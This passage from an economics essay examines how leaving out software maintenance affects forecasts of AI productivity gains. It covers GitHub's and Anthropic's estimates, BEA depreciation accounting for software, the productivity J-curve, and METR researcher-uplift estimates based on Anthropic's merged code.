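Correcting for software maintenance would barely change Acemoglu's forecast, because he took his savings from experiments in writing and customer support rather than coding. Goldman Sachs's much larger 2023 forecast, that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%, started from the share of work in each occupation that AI could do, and programming is only one of hundreds of occupations. Economists still refer to this forecast, for instance in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026).

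GitHub's forecast depends entirely on coding. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards studied 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of the code it suggested. According to DT Next's *AI developer productivity can boost global GDP by $1.5 trillion by 2030*, GitHub then took a projected 45 million professional developers, applied a 30% productivity gain, and got the equivalent of 15 million more (the exact product is 13.5 million). GitHub estimated in 2023 that these additional developers would contribute over $1.5 trillion a year by 2030, or about $100,000 each.

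Accepting 30% of suggestions does not mean producing 30% more, because a developer can accept a line and rewrite it an hour later. Even if the 30% gain is right, it measures output only when the code is written. If later work uses up half of that gain, the $1.5 trillion estimate also falls by half. Dohmke was then chief executive of GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Anthropic's estimate falls between these cases. For *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations*, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that by about 80%. If the whole American economy adopted these models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. Software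 developers account for 19% of that gain, more than any other occupation.

Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 real software tasks with recorded working times and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own estimates. But those records end when somebody closes the task. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't count the time people spend checking or refining the output after a conversation ends, so the estimates probably overstate the time saved somewhat.

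Later work would lower this estimate by more than the simple example suggests, because Anthropic adds up gains as logarithms. A task that takes a fifth of the original time counts as ln 5, or 1.61. If later work uses up half of the time saved, the task takes three fifths of the original time and counts as ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, about two thirds less. If gains shrank by that much on all developers' tasks but no one else's, the forecast would fall from 1.8% a year to about 1.6%. If they shrank by that much in every occupation, it would fall to under 0.6%. The larger risk to the forecast is therefore that AI-assisted work by lawyers or accountants also needs correcting later, and there is much less research on that than on code.

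Anthropic has since adjusted the 1.8 points for how reliably the AI completes each task, which reduced the figure to about 1.0, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. This adjustment accounts for tasks that the AI fails at, but not for maintenance costs, which come from tasks that succeeded and then needed more work.

Another 2026 assessment, from Boston University's Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI), has the same gap. It cites case studies in which AI raised the software produced per developer by 30%, 50% or more, and preliminary evidence that productivity growth in American software development is speeding up. The number of developers has also risen by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared. Rising demand for software would explain that increase, but so would a growing amount of code to maintain, and the number of jobs alone isn't enough to tell which is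 responsible.

None of these forecasts deducts anything for extra maintenance. Some also extend coding results to other work, but Demirer and colleagues warn that gains in coding may not carry over to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

### How national accounts treat software

Until October 1999, the American national accounts, the official statistics behind GDP, treated most software that businesses bought or wrote as a running cost, like electricity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, then began to count it as investment, as BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* describes. Private software investment came to $693 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type* (2025), or a little over 2% of GDP.

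The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) values software that a company writes for its own use, such as an online shop's checkout code, at what it cost to produce, mainly programmers' pay, because it has no sale price. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) explains that only new or significantly enhanced software counts as investment. No survey records how programmers divide their time, so BEA assumes they spend about half of it on such work and counts half their wages.

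If the shop employs ten programmers at $100,000 each, the accounts therefore show $500,000 of their wages as investment, whether they spent the year building features or repairing old ones. If AI-written code pushed the share of time spent on repairs from 50% to 70% across the economy, measured investment in in-house software would stay the same, though a larger share of it would be maintenance.

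BEA also has to assume how fast software loses value, and it uses 33% a year for custom and in-house software and 55% for packaged software. It gets these rates by dividing 1.65 by an assumed service life, which is five years for custom and in-house software and three for packaged. The 1.65 is an average for equipment that the economists Hulten and Wykoff derived partly from resale prices of goods such as tractors and trucks. BEA set the service lives "judgmentally" in 1999 and knew of no later studies of software when it published the rates. The rates are still in use, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026).

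Some kinds of software lose value much faster than that. Zhang and colleagues studied a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models and found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, though its code and weights still work as before. Much of this decline reflects the market's rapid growth, and the typical model still on sale a year later earned about as much as before. The study covers the models, not the code they write, but it shows how badly a rate from 1999 can fit a new kind of software.

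### When 30% more software adds nothing

If AI-written code loses value sooner, the economy can invest more in software every year without ending up with more of it. The stock of software stops growing when each year's investment only replaces what that year's depreciation takes away:

long-run stock = yearly investment ÷ yearly depreciation rate

With investment of 100 a year and depreciation of 33%, the stock settles at about 303. If AI raises investment by 30% and the depreciation rate also rises by 30%, from 33% to about 43%, the stock stays the same. That rise in depreciation is equivalent to the average service life falling from five years to a little under four.

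| Yearly investment | Yearly depreciation | Long-run stock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 303 | – |
| 130 | 33% | 394 | 30% more |
| 130 | 37% | 355 | 17% more |
| 130 | 43% | 303 | none |

BEA also takes off half a year's depreciation in the year of purchase. With that refinement, the gain disappears at about 41%.

The 37% in the third row comes from Xia and Miller, who found that developers changed AI-written lines at 1.11 times the rate for human-written ones. If value disappeared at the same rate as lines, depreciation would rise from 33% to about 37%, and more than half of the gain in the stock would remain. At the upper end of their interval, 1.45, depreciation would be 48%, enough to wipe out the gain. Under the lower ratios from Rahman and colleagues, AI-written code would last longer and the stock would grow by more than 30%. Converting lines to value is crude, since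 code can also last for bad reasons. So 43% is possible, but the survival studies don't make it the most likely figure.

If depreciation rose to 43%, BEA's accounts would still show a stock of 394 because BEA holds service lives constant. That would overstate the stock by 30%.

GDP would also look better than it should, because it includes all investment, even the part that only replaces what the economy has lost. In the last row, GDP is higher by 30 every year, but net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, is no higher. A 30% increase in software investment from its 2024 level would be about $208 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. A forecast that AI will raise GDP by that much could therefore come true without leaving anybody better off. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) similarly argues that spending on data centres adds much less to net income than to gross income, because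 companies have to replace the equipment so often.

Measured productivity growth may be less sensitive to errors in depreciation rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tested this by replacing the American rates for buildings and equipment with faster Canadian ones. The estimated stocks of capital fell substantially, but the growth of total factor productivity hardly changed. However, the test applied the faster rates to the whole period. A rate that rose partway through, as it would if AI-written code were shorter-lived, would affect measured growth more, because official figures that kept the old rate would show software capital growing when it wasn't.

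Official data on software investment are also a poor measure of AI's effect so far. BLS points out that publishers, a group that includes software companies, more than doubled their software investment in 2022. But ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so generative AI can't explain much of the increase. The figures also measure spending, which may not have raised productivity.

### Why the statistics may understate AI instead

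New technologies often lower measured productivity before raising it. Companies first have to retrain people, reorganise work and document what they know, which takes time that could have gone into sales. This work creates an asset, but the accounts mostly treat the spending as a running cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) after its graph, which dips and then climbs.

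Suppose the shop's staff spend a tenth of the year turning the checkout's unwritten rules into tests and instructions for agents, and the shop sells 10% less as a result. Measured output per hour falls by 10%, although the team has built something useful. Two years later, agents can change the checkout safely and output per hour is 15% above its old level. The statistics record this gain but not the investment behind it, so they understate the shop's productivity in the first year and overstate it afterwards.

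Evidence from earlier technologies supports this. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson and Hitt's finding that computers improved companies' performance through changes in how they organised work, not through the hardware alone. The think tank Brookings argues that the same problem now affects AI, because companies record much of what they build with it, such as their own datasets and prompt libraries, as operating costs.

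The accounts for in-house software have another gap that hides gains from AI. If a team builds twice as much for the same wages, its recorded investment in dollars stays the same. BEA would capture the increase only if its price index fell as programmers became more productive. Its index for in-house software combines the price of packaged software with a measure of costs such as programmers' wages, and it adjusts for productivity mainly with a general BLS index. If AI doubles what programmers produce but raises productivity elsewhere only slightly, much of the doubling won't appear in the accounts.

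Technical debt distorts the statistics in the opposite direction. It is an unrecorded liability, so measured productivity rises at first and falls when the team has to do the work it put off. The J-curve therefore doesn't show that today's statistics are too low. That depends on whether companies are mostly building unrecorded tests, documentation and skills, or mostly putting off work. So far there is evidence of both, including the extra test code that GitClear's regular AI users wrote and the unreviewed changes at the company that ordered doubled output.

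Forecasters have also mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Anthropic's 1.8% estimate is based on no improvement for ten years, and Acemoglu's savings figures are based on tools now several generations old. Better models may increase the saving on each task by more than maintenance reduces it, and may also do much of the maintenance more cheaply. For the economy as a whole, an error of a few tenths of a point from leaving out software maintenance is small compared with the uncertainty about what AI will be able to do.

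### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Leaving maintenance out could matter more in forecasts of AI speeding up its own development, because code makes up much more of that work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used that figure to estimate researcher uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to match the gain from AI. He stressed that some of his colleagues disagree.

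Kwa started from a standard economic model in which output depends on both code and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of about 2.83 times.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same increase. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with important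 code than with minor scripts, it fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a line of code merged in 2026 is worth as much as one from before 2025. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. That estimate comes from ten people and has an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code.

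Maintenance requires another deduction, because repairs inflate the count of merged lines just as they inflate counts of pull requests and releases. The last row of the table shows the result if repairs make up a fifth of Rush's 2.5, a share chosen only for illustration.

| Assumption about the merged code | Useful code, compared with before | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
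| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Rush's estimate | 2.5 times | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Rush's estimate, with a fifth spent on repairs | 2 times | 1.41 | 1.21 |

The last column uses a formula that Kwa quotes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so the formula raises the uplift to the power 0.55. Computing power is held constant here. The formula helps reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

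Researcher uplift would fall below 2 only if the amount of useful code had risen less than fourfold, which would mean that more than half of the merged code was padding, rework or barely useful. Because uplift depends on the square root of the amount of useful code, halving that amount lowers uplift by only 29%, whereas halving the net saving in the simple growth forecast halved the result.

Kwa thinks wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times. Since the newer models don't seem much wordier, most of the later rise should be real. He also assumed that AI helps only with code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83 figure would become 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5.

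That argument works for wordiness but less well for maintenance. Repairs tend to come after the code they fix, so a company that merged twice as much code in one quarter should expect more repairs in the next. Repairs could therefore make up a growing share of merged code as the total rises, and counting merged lines would make that growth look like progress.

### Research code that nobody keeps

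Some research code needs far less upkeep than the shop's checkout. A script that runs one experiment, draws a graph and is never opened again has no customers, changing tax rules or later developers. If such code takes only 25 hours to maintain for every 100 hours spent building it, maintenance would have to more than double to cancel a 30% saving on building, whereas a 13% rise was enough for ordinary software.

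But Anthropic's figure covers only merged code, and researchers often don't merge a script they intend to throw away. Long-lived code, such as the systems that train models and serve them to customers, therefore probably makes up a larger share of the eightfold increase than of all the code researchers write. These systems need the same upkeep as other large programs, and faults in them can delay everyone's experiments.

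Faults in short-lived code also cause losses that nobody would call maintenance. A script that mislabels its data may never be repaired, because nobody notices the error, but the researchers will draw the wrong conclusion and may spend weeks on experiments based on it. Counts of lines of code, reverts and bug fixes would not capture these losses.

Anthropic could greatly reduce this uncertainty with its own records. Kwa suggests that internal data would show to what extent new code is equivalent to old code. The eightfold figure would be a better measure of research output if Anthropic separated repairs from new work and counted how much of each quarter's code is still in use a year later.
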